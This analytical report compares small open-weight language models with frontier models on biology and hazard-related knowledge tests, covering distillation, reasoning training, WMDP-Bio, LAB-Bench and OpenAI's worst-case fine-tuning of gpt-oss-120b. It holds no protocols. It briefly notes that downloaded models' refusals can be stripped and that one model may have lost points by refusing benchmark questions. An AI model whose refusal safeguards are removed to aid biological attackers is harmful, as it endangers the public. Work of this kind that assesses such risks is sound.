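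DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical route for small models. Its comparison tested only one reinforcement learning recipe, so it does not show a limit to what reinforcement learning can do. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B differently, first on a small set of worked solutions that QwQ-32B wrote and Alibaba filtered, and then with reinforcement learning on 3,995 questions. The resulting model scored 68.8% on GPQA Diamond, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Before post-training, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5 32B had scored almost the same on GPQA, 49.5% and 48.0%, so a better starting score explains little of the difference. Qwen3's newer pre-training data may still have made it easier to improve. DeepSeek also expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would have raised its distilled models' scores substantially.

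### Qwen3: distillation from large to small models

Alibaba used the full procedure only for its largest dense model (Qwen3-32B) and its 235-billion-parameter flagship. It then distilled these two into the other six Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

Alibaba first trained the student on text that the teachers had written, as in DeepSeek's method. The student then wrote its own answers, and Alibaba trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each position by reducing the KL divergence. Because these answers contain the student's typical mistakes, the second phase teaches it what to do after making them, which it would not learn from the teacher's solutions alone.

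The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares this second phase with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion model:

| Training of the 8-billion model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.6% | 55.0% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by matching the teacher's probabilities | 63.3% | 74.4% | 1,800 |

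Distillation scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the computing time, not counting the teacher's own training. This comparison is cleaner than DeepSeek's because both runs began from the same model. The additional training used only mathematics and programming questions, yet the score on a science test rose by up to 7.7 points. Such questions are unlikely to have taught the model new biology or chemistry, so it probably became better at using what it already knew.

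Post-training continued to improve after the first release. A later 4-billion-parameter model, labelled 2507, scored 62.0% on GPQA without a separate thinking phase, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), compared with 41.7% for the original in the same mode. The new score equals that of DeepSeek's 32-billion student, which has eight times as many parameters. The updated model's score on the 2025 AIME also rose, from 19.1% to 47.4%, which suggests that it had learned to write out more of its working in the answer itself. Epoch AI's warning that small models may have been tuned to benchmarks also applies to these gains.

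### s1-32B: a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get strong reasoning from an existing model. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with some from olympiads in biology and other sciences. They had Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed Google model, write a solution to each. They then removed badly formatted questions and those that Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters could already answer. From the rest, they picked 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions.

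Training Qwen2.5 32B on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips and raised its GPQA Diamond score from 49.0% to 56.6%. A further technique, budget forcing, raised it to 59.6%. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the stop signal and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. The gain is limited because the model begins to repeat itself if the software does this too many times.

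The result is only 2.5 points, or about five questions, below the 62.1% that DeepSeek reported for its 32-billion-parameter student model, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. The testers used different settings, so the exact gap is uncertain. The same team's follow-up model, s1.1, scores 63.6% in Epoch AI's table.

The choice of examples mattered. Picking 1,000 at random, or only for length or variety, lowered AIME scores by about 30% on average, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. The solutions did not all have to be correct, and an automatic check judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process.

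Training on a thousand solutions, nearly half of them wrong, cannot have given s1-32B much scientific knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained weights. The work presents s1-32B as its own model, so its conclusion is not independent, but the small amount of training makes it plausible. For biology, this implies that short post-training can bring out more of what a model knows, up to a limit set by its pre-training.

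### More pre-training data per parameter

Longer pre-training can raise that limit. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for Qwen2.5. The 8-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, more than 200 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Alibaba also extracted text from many PDF documents and increased the share of science and reasoning material later in pre-training.

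The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for the models before post-training, and so before any distillation or reasoning training. On MMLU, a broad exam of textbook knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.2%, and Qwen3 8B, trained on twice as much data, scored 76.9%. Qwen2.5 14B, which has twice as many parameters as the 7B model and was trained on the same amount of data, scored 79.7%. For broad knowledge, doubling the size apparently helped more than doubling the data.

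The ranking reverses on GPQA, where the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% and Qwen2.5 14B scored 32.8%. But these early GPQA scores are erratic. The new 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.9%, lower than the 8-billion model, even though it was trained on the same data and has more parameters.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because Alibaba changed the data mixture and the model design at the same time. The new training set included trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code written by Qwen2.5 models, so part of Qwen3's pre-training was a form of distillation. This distillation could pass on facts because it involved far more text than post-training does.

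### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Users can switch Qwen3's thinking phase on or off. Comparing the two modes partly separates the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge, because both use the same parameters and therefore the same stored facts. The table shows this comparison, along with each model's MMLU score before post-training as a rough measure of knowledge.

| Qwen3 model | MMLU before post-training | GPQA Diamond, thinking off | GPQA Diamond, thinking on |
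|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 53% | 23% | 28% |
| 1.7B | 63% | 29% | 40% |
| 4B | 73% | 42% | 56% |
| 8B | 77% | 39% | 62% |
| 14B | 81% | 55% | 64% |
| 32B | 84% | 55% | 68% |
| 235B-A22B | 88% | 63% | 71% |

On this test, the 4-billion-parameter model with thinking on does about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model with thinking off. Thinking helps the 0.6-billion-parameter model much less. Its score stays near the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it contains too little knowledge for reasoning to help.

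Alibaba did not publish the scores by subject, so it is unclear how much of this applies to biology. Biology makes up only about a tenth of the questions. If thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's physics and chemistry scores by 25 points and its biology score not at all, the total would still rise by the 23 points in the table. DeepSeek did compare V3 and R1 by subject on MMLU-Pro, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports improvements in every field, with the largest in mathematics and physics.

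Gains are smaller on tests that ask directly for facts. SimpleQA consists of short questions about little-known facts, with no answer options. R1 scored 30.1% on it and V3 scored 24.9%, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 12 on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, 60.0% to 49.9%, but much lower on SimpleQA, 7.0% to 38.2%. A model can therefore match or beat an earlier frontier model on GPQA while correctly answering far fewer questions about obscure facts. DeepSeek published no SimpleQA scores for its distilled students, so the size of this gap for them is uncertain.

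Giving a model more time to reason does not yet seem to be an effective way to improve its results on tasks that depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reached this conclusion after testing 14 reasoning models, including R1 distillations, Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, with increasing amounts of reasoning. For the distillations and Qwen3 models, it extended the reasoning by adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

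The evidence closest to biology comes mainly from medicine. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on questions that experts had labelled as testing either reasoning or knowledge, then applied it to other biomedical benchmarks. The classifier labelled only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. This share is approximate, because the classifier was about 81% accurate on labelled questions held out from training. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored the facts in models' written solutions separately from the quality of the reasoning. On all but one of the medical benchmarks, accuracy was more closely related to the score for facts than to the score for reasoning.

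That study also compared Qwen2.5 7B with DeepSeek's distilled model of 7 billion parameters. The distilled model started from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B, so differences in medical knowledge between the two models compared may come from the starting model rather than the distillation.

*MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, shows that the benefit of reasoning training depends on the question format. On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, ordinary models scored 5.5 points lower on reasoning questions than on questions about factual understanding, while reasoning models scored 2.2 points lower. When the models had to write their own answers, the gap was nearly the same for both groups, at 7.8 and 7.3 points. The distilled DeepSeek models often turned these open questions into multiple-choice ones by inventing options. Reasoning may help partly by letting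 a model compare the options and rule some out. If so, scores on multiple-choice biology tests would overstate how much reasoning helps with open problems.

A small model can also get missing facts from outside. In *Knowledge-Augmented Long-CoT Generation for Complex Biomolecular Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better on questions about biological molecules when their reasoning drew on structured knowledge than when they had only ordinary distillation. The result comes from the method's developers and mainly from one benchmark. It suggests that a lack of knowledge was limiting these models, since the versions with and without structured knowledge had both learned to write out long reasoning.

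Distillation can raise a model's accuracy while making its reasoning worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model's reasoning steps before and after distillation. Accuracy rose, but so did the error rate in every kind of step, by 16 to 20 percentage points for most kinds. The distilled model's explanations contained more errors even on questions that both versions answered correctly. A multiple-choice test does not detect these errors, but they would matter to someone who relied on the explanation to plan or correct an experiment.

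## What small open models score on biology knowledge tests

Qwen2.5 32B, a small open model with no distillation or reasoning training, scores 80.7% on WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge close to hazardous biology. GPT-4 scored 81.6%. If the two figures are comparable, the small model came within one percentage point of a former frontier model.

Most of the evidence on what small models know about hazard-related biology comes from WMDP-Bio, whose questions are public and quick to run. The scores come from different studies that used different settings, and some of those studies were not designed to compare small models with frontier ones.

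### WMDP-Bio scores since 2023

WMDP-Bio's creators published its first scores in 2024, testing two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, with GPT-4 as an upper bound. Yi-34B, released in November 2023, trailed GPT-4 by 5.3 points. On two MMLU subjects, it scored 88.2% against GPT-4's 93.9% in college biology and 56.6% against 58.2% in virology. Small models were therefore not far behind GPT-4 on textbook-style questions before 2024.

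Several later scores come from research on unlearning, because researchers have to measure what a model knows before they try to remove some of that knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports a score before unlearning for OpenBioLLM-8B, a version of Llama 3 with extra biomedical training. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores before unlearning for two of the DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

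The largest set of scores comes from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the risks of 18 open and closed models, seven of them small. The lab ran every model with the same software and nearly the same settings, so its scores are the easiest to compare with one another.

The table lists only unmodified models. GPT-4 is the oldest frontier model with a score, so the last column gives the difference between each model's score and GPT-4's in percentage points.

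| Model | Parameters | Released | WMDP-Bio | Measured by | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small, no reasoning training** | | | | | |
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | October 2023 | 65.5% | WMDP's creators | −16.1 |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | November 2023 | 76.3% | WMDP's creators | −5.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 8 billion | April 2024 | 69.0% | *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* | −12.6 |
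| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | July 2024 | 71.6% | Shanghai AI Lab | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 billion | September 2024 | 73.5% | Shanghai AI Lab | −8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 billion | September 2024 | 80.7% | Shanghai AI Lab | −0.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | March 2025 | 79.4% | Shanghai AI Lab | −2.2 |
| **Small, with reasoning training** | | | | | |
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 8 billion | January 2025 | 61.8% (part of WMDP not named) | Wang and colleagues | −19.8 |
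| R1 distillation, Qwen 14B | 15 billion | January 2025 | 75.7% (part of WMDP not named) | Wang and colleagues | −5.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 33 billion | March 2025 | 82.2% | Shanghai AI Lab | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 8 billion | April 2025 | 78.6% | Shanghai AI Lab | −3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 33 billion | April 2025 | 83.4% | Shanghai AI Lab | +1.8 |
| **Closed models** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 | not published | March 2023 | 81.6% | WMDP's creators | 0 |
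| GPT-4o, later version | not published | November 2024 | 85.5% | Shanghai AI Lab | +3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | not published | February 2025 | 87.1% | Shanghai AI Lab | +5.5 |
| o4-mini | not published | April 2025 | 87.7% | Shanghai AI Lab | +6.1 |

All of these figures come from testers outside the company that made the model. Wang and colleagues call their test only "WMDP", but the example question they print is about biology.

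QwQ-32B and Qwen3 32B are the only small models in the table that score above GPT-4, but their lead is too small to rely on. The WMDP paper took whichever of the letters A to D a model rated most probable as its answer, while the Shanghai lab let models write a response and set no length limit for reasoning models. The number of questions also differed. Even without these differences, a score near 80% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The table supports the claim that the best small models of early 2025 were roughly level with GPT-4, but not a finer ranking.

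The Shanghai results allow a cleaner comparison, and it is less favourable to the small models. None of the seven scored as high as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Qwen3 32B came closest, at 2.1 points (about 27 questions) behind. It trailed o4-mini, which was released in the same month as Qwen3 32B, by 4.3 points (about 55 questions). If both it and o4-mini correctly answered all 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues found answerable from the options alone, the gap on the remaining 868 would be 6.3 points.

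Qwen3 32B scored slightly higher than one newer closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, which got 83.0% with thinking off. But the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.3% in the same mode. Claude Sonnet 4 may have lost points by refusing questions, in which case its score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

### The range in which the test separates models

The 18 models in the Shanghai report span 16 points on WMDP-Bio, from 71.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.7% for o4-mini. On GPQA Diamond, the same two models are 53 points apart, at 25.2% and 77.8%. A model can therefore score at chance on difficult science questions and still answer more than 70% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

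A score near the bottom of the scale may reflect little knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch and stopped once it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. A model can get roughly that score by guessing and using clues in the answer options.

The highest achievable score is probably below 100%. Justen ran each of his eight benchmarks ten times on models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Scores on the biology questions in WMDP and MMLU levelled off well below 100%, which he took as a sign of saturation and of errors in the questions. If some official answers are wrong, o4-mini may already be near the highest score a knowledgeable model can get, and part of its remaining lead over a small model reflects agreement with those wrong answers.

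The human baseline doesn't help much in judging these scores. Shanghai AI Lab uses 60.5%, the score of two experts who had up to a week and no outside resources. Every model in its report scored higher, as Zephyr-7B had in 2023. Two people can't represent a field as broad as the one tested, and few biologists know all of its subfields. The lab says the models' scores may be a sign that the test is saturated, but it also concludes that language models have made hazardous knowledge widely accessible.

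### Size and pre-training

Larger models of the same family score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. Qwen2.5 rises from 73.5% with 7 billion parameters to 80.7% with 32 billion, but only to 81.3% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1 rises from 71.6% with 8 billion to 83.2% with 70 billion and 85.1% with 405 billion. A model of about 30 billion parameters gets most of the benefit of size on this test, which is one reason small models look so close to the frontier here.

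Newer pre-training also helps. With thinking switched off, Qwen3 8B scores 77.0%, 3.5 points more than Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen3 32B scores 82.9%, 2.2 points more than its predecessor. Post-training changed at the same time, so it could account for some of the difference.

The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained shows what happens with much less data. It saw 550 billion tokens, against about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B. By the usual rule, its training compute was

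6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

about a thirtieth of the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models are similar in size but roughly 20 points apart on WMDP-Bio. The quality and mixture of the data differed too, so the gap isn't a clean measure of quantity. It does suggest that a small model's score depends heavily on how long its developer trained it.

Extra training on biomedical text has no comparable effect in these data. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 69.0%, slightly below the 71.6% of the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. The two models start from different versions of Llama and different testers scored them, so the biomedical training may still have helped a little. Even so, OpenBioLLM-8B scored far below the 32-billion-parameter models.

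### Distilled models and their base models

DeepSeek built its 8-billion-parameter distillation on Llama 3.1 8B. Distillation raised that model's score on GPQA Diamond by 16 points, according to figures from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But on WMDP-Bio, Wang and colleagues measured 61.8% for the distilled model, almost 10 points below the 71.6% that the Shanghai lab measured for the ordinary instruction-following version.

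Distillation may not have lowered the Llama model's WMDP score, because the settings Wang and colleagues used seem to produce low scores. On GPQA Diamond, they measured 38.9% for the distilled Llama model and 50.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, 9 to 10 points below DeepSeek's own figures. If their WMDP scores are too low by a similar amount, the distilled Llama model would score about the same as the ordinary one.

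The 14-billion-parameter distillation scored 75.7%. The Shanghai lab did not test Qwen2.5 14B, but its scores for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, 73.5% and 80.7%, suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model would score between them without distillation. The distilled model's score is also in that range. Neither of the two cases shows any sign that distillation raised the biology score, but the comparisons are too rough to rule out a gain of a few points.

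Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the reasoning that the distilled models wrote before answering. The reasoning passed if it contained relevant facts, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. It passed on 72.5% of the questions for the Llama distillation and 86.5% for the Qwen one, in each case about 11 points more than the share of correct final answers. So on at least one question in ten, the model wrote something relevant but still chose the wrong answer. This is weak evidence that the scores understate the models' knowledge, because a single relevant fact was enough to pass.

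### Reasoning training in biology and in chemistry

The Shanghai results are a better test of what reasoning adds, although they include no R1 distillations. QwQ-32B is Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training, and the lab ran Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on. The table gives the score without reasoning first. WMDP-Chem is the chemistry part of WMDP, and SeqQA is the part of LAB-Bench on DNA and protein sequences. In the toxicity test, a model predicts whether a protein is toxic.

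| Comparison | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem | SeqQA | Protein toxicity | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → QwQ-32B | 80.7 → 82.2 | 59.8 → 69.6 | 29.7 → 41.0 | 76.7 → 85.5 | 49.5 → 54.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off → on | 77.0 → 78.6 | 54.7 → 61.8 | 32.3 → 40.2 | 47.1 → 84.7 | 44.9 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off → on | 82.9 → 83.4 | 60.3 → 67.2 | 36.3 → 39.9 | 80.4 → 86.4 | 53.5 → 68.2 |
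| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 86.3 → 87.1 | 72.3 → 75.3 | 47.3 → 57.2 | 72.5 → 86.7 | 67.7 → 75.8 |

Reasoning adds between 0.5 and 1.6 points on WMDP-Bio. Any one of these four differences could be chance, but all are positive, so the gain is probably real, though small. The gains are larger on every other test in the table.

The chemistry column is the most useful comparison because both parts of WMDP have the same four-option format and origin. Reasoning adds 7 to 10 points in chemistry for the three small-model rows. The biology questions leave less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the smaller gain in biology, since reasoning removes 3% to 8% of the small models' errors there, compared with 16% to 24% in chemistry. Chemistry questions more often require working something out, whereas Wang and colleagues remark that questions in fields such as biology often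 need little reasoning.

The WMDP-Bio results agree with the earlier ones on SimpleQA and medical questions. Qwen2.5 32B already scored nearly as high on WMDP-Bio as QwQ-32B did after reasoning training, so reasoning training explains little of why small models caught up with GPT-4 on this test. Sufficient model size and pre-training data explain most of it.

With thinking on, Qwen3 8B scores 84.7% on protein toxicity, close to the 32-billion-parameter model's 86.4% and above GPT-4o's 82.2%. With thinking off, it scores 47.1%, which is no better than chance if the only possible answers are toxic and not toxic. Unlike on WMDP-Bio, thinking seems to bring out much ability that the model otherwise fails to use. Part of the jump could also come from the model failing to follow the answer format with thinking off.

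Justen found similar results. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not substantially improve their biology scores, but the longer built-in reasoning of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically did. The size of the benefit varied across benchmarks, and his finding concerns large closed models.

### LAB-Bench

Shanghai AI Lab also ran several parts of LAB-Bench, the test of everyday research skills. The expert scores in the table come from the benchmark's creators.

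| | SeqQA (sequences) | Cloning scenarios | LitQA2 (papers) | SuppQA (supplements) | DbQA (databases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 79.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 33.3% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 22.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 33.2% | 24.2% | 18.6% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.7% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 41.0% | 38.7% | 37.2% | 17.1% | 23.7% |
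| Qwen3 32B | 39.9% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.2% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 62.7% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 28.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about the scientific literature, almost certainly because of the test's format. LAB-Bench offers "insufficient information" as an option, and its questions on papers, supplements and databases assume that the model can look things up, but the Shanghai lab gave the models no tools. A model that chooses that option gets no credit, while one that guesses is sometimes right. Qwen2.5 32B's 1.2% on SuppQA is far below what random guessing would score, which makes sense only if the model kept choosing an option such as "insufficient information". The scores in these three columns reflect how readily a model guesses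 as much as what it knows, so they should not count as evidence that small models have caught up.

There are only 33 cloning questions, so each is worth about three points. The lab ran them three times to reduce noise, but QwQ-32B's 20-point lead over GPT-4o is still a difference of about seven questions.

That leaves SeqQA as the most informative column, although its creators also expected models to use tools. On SeqQA, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 32B are level with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trail o4-mini by more than 20 points, compared with 4 to 6 points on WMDP-Bio.

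Frontier scores on SeqQA have kept rising. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that launched a platform for tracking frontier risks in 2025, reports in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that GPT-5 reached 71.5%, against 79% for experts. Concordia AI also compared open-weight and closed models of all sizes from 15 developers. It found them similar in capability and safety in most of the areas it tracks, except biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The summary gives no scores for individual small models, and its biology results include tests of refusal as well as knowledge.

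### The Shanghai lab's warning line

Shanghai AI Lab used its scores to sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards, and development or release of a red-zone model should stop. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, but it said a firmer claim would need a detailed study of how an attacker might use them.

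For biological knowledge, the line between green and yellow depends on an average of four numbers:

safety score = [(1 − WMDP-Bio) + (1 − protein toxicity) + refusal rate on test 1 + refusal rate on test 2] / 4.

The two refusal tests consist of harmful biology requests that a model should refuse. The lab set the line at a safety score of 55%, which a model would get if it matched the experts' 60.5% on WMDP-Bio, scored 80% on protein toxicity and refused 80% of the requests in each refusal test. A model with a lower safety score falls on the yellow side of the line.

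Llama 3.1 8B refused 100% and 74.0% of the harmful requests. Its safety score is (0.284 + 0.520 + 1.000 + 0.740) / 4 = 64%, well within the green zone. Qwen3 32B with thinking on had higher knowledge scores and refused only 35.7% and 19.0%, so its safety score is 21%. o4-mini had the highest knowledge scores of all but still reached a safety score of 49% because it refused most of the requests.

This mixture suits closed models better than open ones. Half of the safety score depends on refusals, and anyone who downloads a model can change how it behaves. Without any refusals, Llama 3.1 8B would score 20%. For an open-weight model, the two knowledge terms measure the risk better than the average does.

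The lab also cautions that it may have underestimated the models, because it made little effort to get the best possible answers out of them. But it cites earlier trials in which people with access to language models did no better than people with only the internet, even though GPT-4 already answered most WMDP questions correctly at the time.

### Models and tests without a score

The WMDP-Bio table lacks the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the small model that would be most useful for judging distillation. The Shanghai lab tested the full R1, which scored 86.3%, but none of the distilled models. Google's small Gemma models are also missing. The study described earlier tested a 2-billion-parameter Google model, but used a much stricter measure than ordinary accuracy.

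The table also stops at April 2025, so it has no scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma 4, Inkling 2 Mini or Qwen4-35B-A3B. The later version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology. WMDP-Bio scores for the newer models would probably add little anyway, because Qwen3 32B was already so close to the best result.

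The Shanghai lab lists its lack of access to the Virology Capabilities Test as a limitation of its study. Justen was able to use the roughly 100 questions without images. The best score on these rose more than fourfold between the models of late 2022 and those of April 2025, and o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. WMDP-Bio could not have shown a gain that large, because GPT-4 had already answered four in five of its questions correctly.

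## Troubleshooting, free-response and agent tasks

In harder biology tests, a model must write a long answer, find the error in a failed experiment or carry out a multi-step task with software tools. Testers have mostly given these tasks to open-weight models too large for a home computer. In August 2025, the best of these models outscored biology experts on long written answers. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, they scored below the median expert, as did o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time.

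A large open model's score is a rough upper bound for small models released around the same time, but a poor guide to the scores of later ones. By Alibaba's figures, the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores higher on GPQA Diamond than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, released eight months earlier.

### The 20-billion and 120-billion versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models together. The 20-billion version is a small model that can run on 16 gigabytes of memory. The 120-billion version has 117 billion parameters and needs a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes.

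OpenAI's published biology hazard tests cover only the 120-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores on general tests for the 20-billion-parameter version. The table compares the two models without tools, at the highest reasoning setting where OpenAI reports scores for more than one.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Difference in points |
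|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.7% | 92.5% | 0.8 |
| MMLU (textbook knowledge) | 85.3% | 90.0% | 4.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 80.1% | 8.6 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 6.7% | 16.8% | 10.1 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 42.5% | 57.6% | 15.1 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult subset) | 10.8% | 30.0% | 19.2 |

The small model nearly matches the large one in competition mathematics but falls further behind on tests that require more knowledge. Its score on SimpleQA is less than a quarter of R1's. OpenAI expected this result, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

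Of these tests, HealthBench is the closest to a free-response biology test, although it does not measure hazardous capability. The model writes replies in realistic conversations with patients and health professionals. gpt-oss-20b scored slightly higher than o1, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model of December 2024, so a small model can match an earlier frontier model on written answers too. But it scored 15 points below gpt-oss-120b, which scored about the same as o3, the newest frontier model.

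Longer reasoning helped the small model much less in these conversations than on multiple-choice science questions. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting added 14.7 points on GPQA Diamond but only 2.1 on HealthBench. On HealthBench's difficult subset, the model did best at the middle setting.

### Five biology tests of gpt-oss-120b

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o3 and three large open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had modified to perform as well as possible in biology, to estimate what a skilled and well-funded attacker could get out of the model.

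The table combines their tests with those in the model card. "80th percentile" means the score that only a fifth of the experts exceeded.

| Test | Format | Human score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | long written answers | about 20% (experts) | above the experts when they did not refuse |
| Virology troubleshooting, an earlier version of VCT | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | above the average |
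| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | below the median |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 short-answer questions | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below the 80th percentile |

OpenAI wrote the long-form questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat, and another language model grades the answers against detailed criteria. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the experts, but the three other open models scored about the same, so judging by this test, OpenAI's release would have added little to what an attacker could get from those models.

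Frontier models had passed experts on written answers earlier. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, they reached the institute's expert baseline for open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. An expert's low score on such a test may partly reflect the format, because detailed criteria reward complete answers. A model can write at length about every aspect of a question, while a person with limited time may leave points out.

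Correcting protocols was much harder for the models. ProtocolQA, a test from LAB-Bench, was originally multiple choice. OpenAI removed the answer options, along with any clues they contained, so a model had to explain what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Every model, including o3, scored below 42%, the median for nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

The ProtocolQA questions start from published protocols, which a model may have seen in training. OpenAI therefore created TroubleshootingBench, after recommendations from outside reviewers of its methods. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. Twelve other experts answered one question for each of the 52 protocols.

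No model reached the 80th percentile of expert scores, 36.4%. This is weaker evidence of a gap between models and experts than the ProtocolQA result, because a model below the 80th percentile may still do as well as a typical expert. Each question is worth almost two points, so small differences between models mean little.

Models look stronger on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which covers similar skills. Every model scored above 63%, a score that only a fifth of the experts exceeded. The tests also differ in content, so the answer options alone cannot explain the difference. Still, a high score on multiple-choice troubleshooting does not guarantee that a model can diagnose a failed experiment without a list of possible causes.

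### gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 and other open models

Even the modified gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on three of the four biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran within OpenAI. It led by one point on the fourth, the tacit-knowledge test, but the model card lists o3 as the best model on that test. The disagreement may arise because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, while the model card's results are for the final one. Either way, a one-point lead is too small to matter.

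SecureBio ran four further tests. One consisted of the 101 VCT questions without images, since gpt-oss cannot process images. The others covered work with human pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access.

o3 was further ahead in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included long design tasks, agent tasks and conversations with human testers as well as fixed questions. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss-120b generally better than R1-0528 but below o3 in overall reliability and depth. An open model can therefore match a closed one on average question scores and still be less reliable in longer work.

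The test conditions favoured gpt-oss-120b over the other open models. OpenAI let its own models search the web in its internal tests, while R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking had to answer from memory. OpenAI also did not modify these three models to improve their biology results. The fairest comparison uses the released gpt-oss-120b without web access, and on most tests at least one of the other open models scored at or near its level. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both versions of gpt-oss-120b did significantly better than the other open models.

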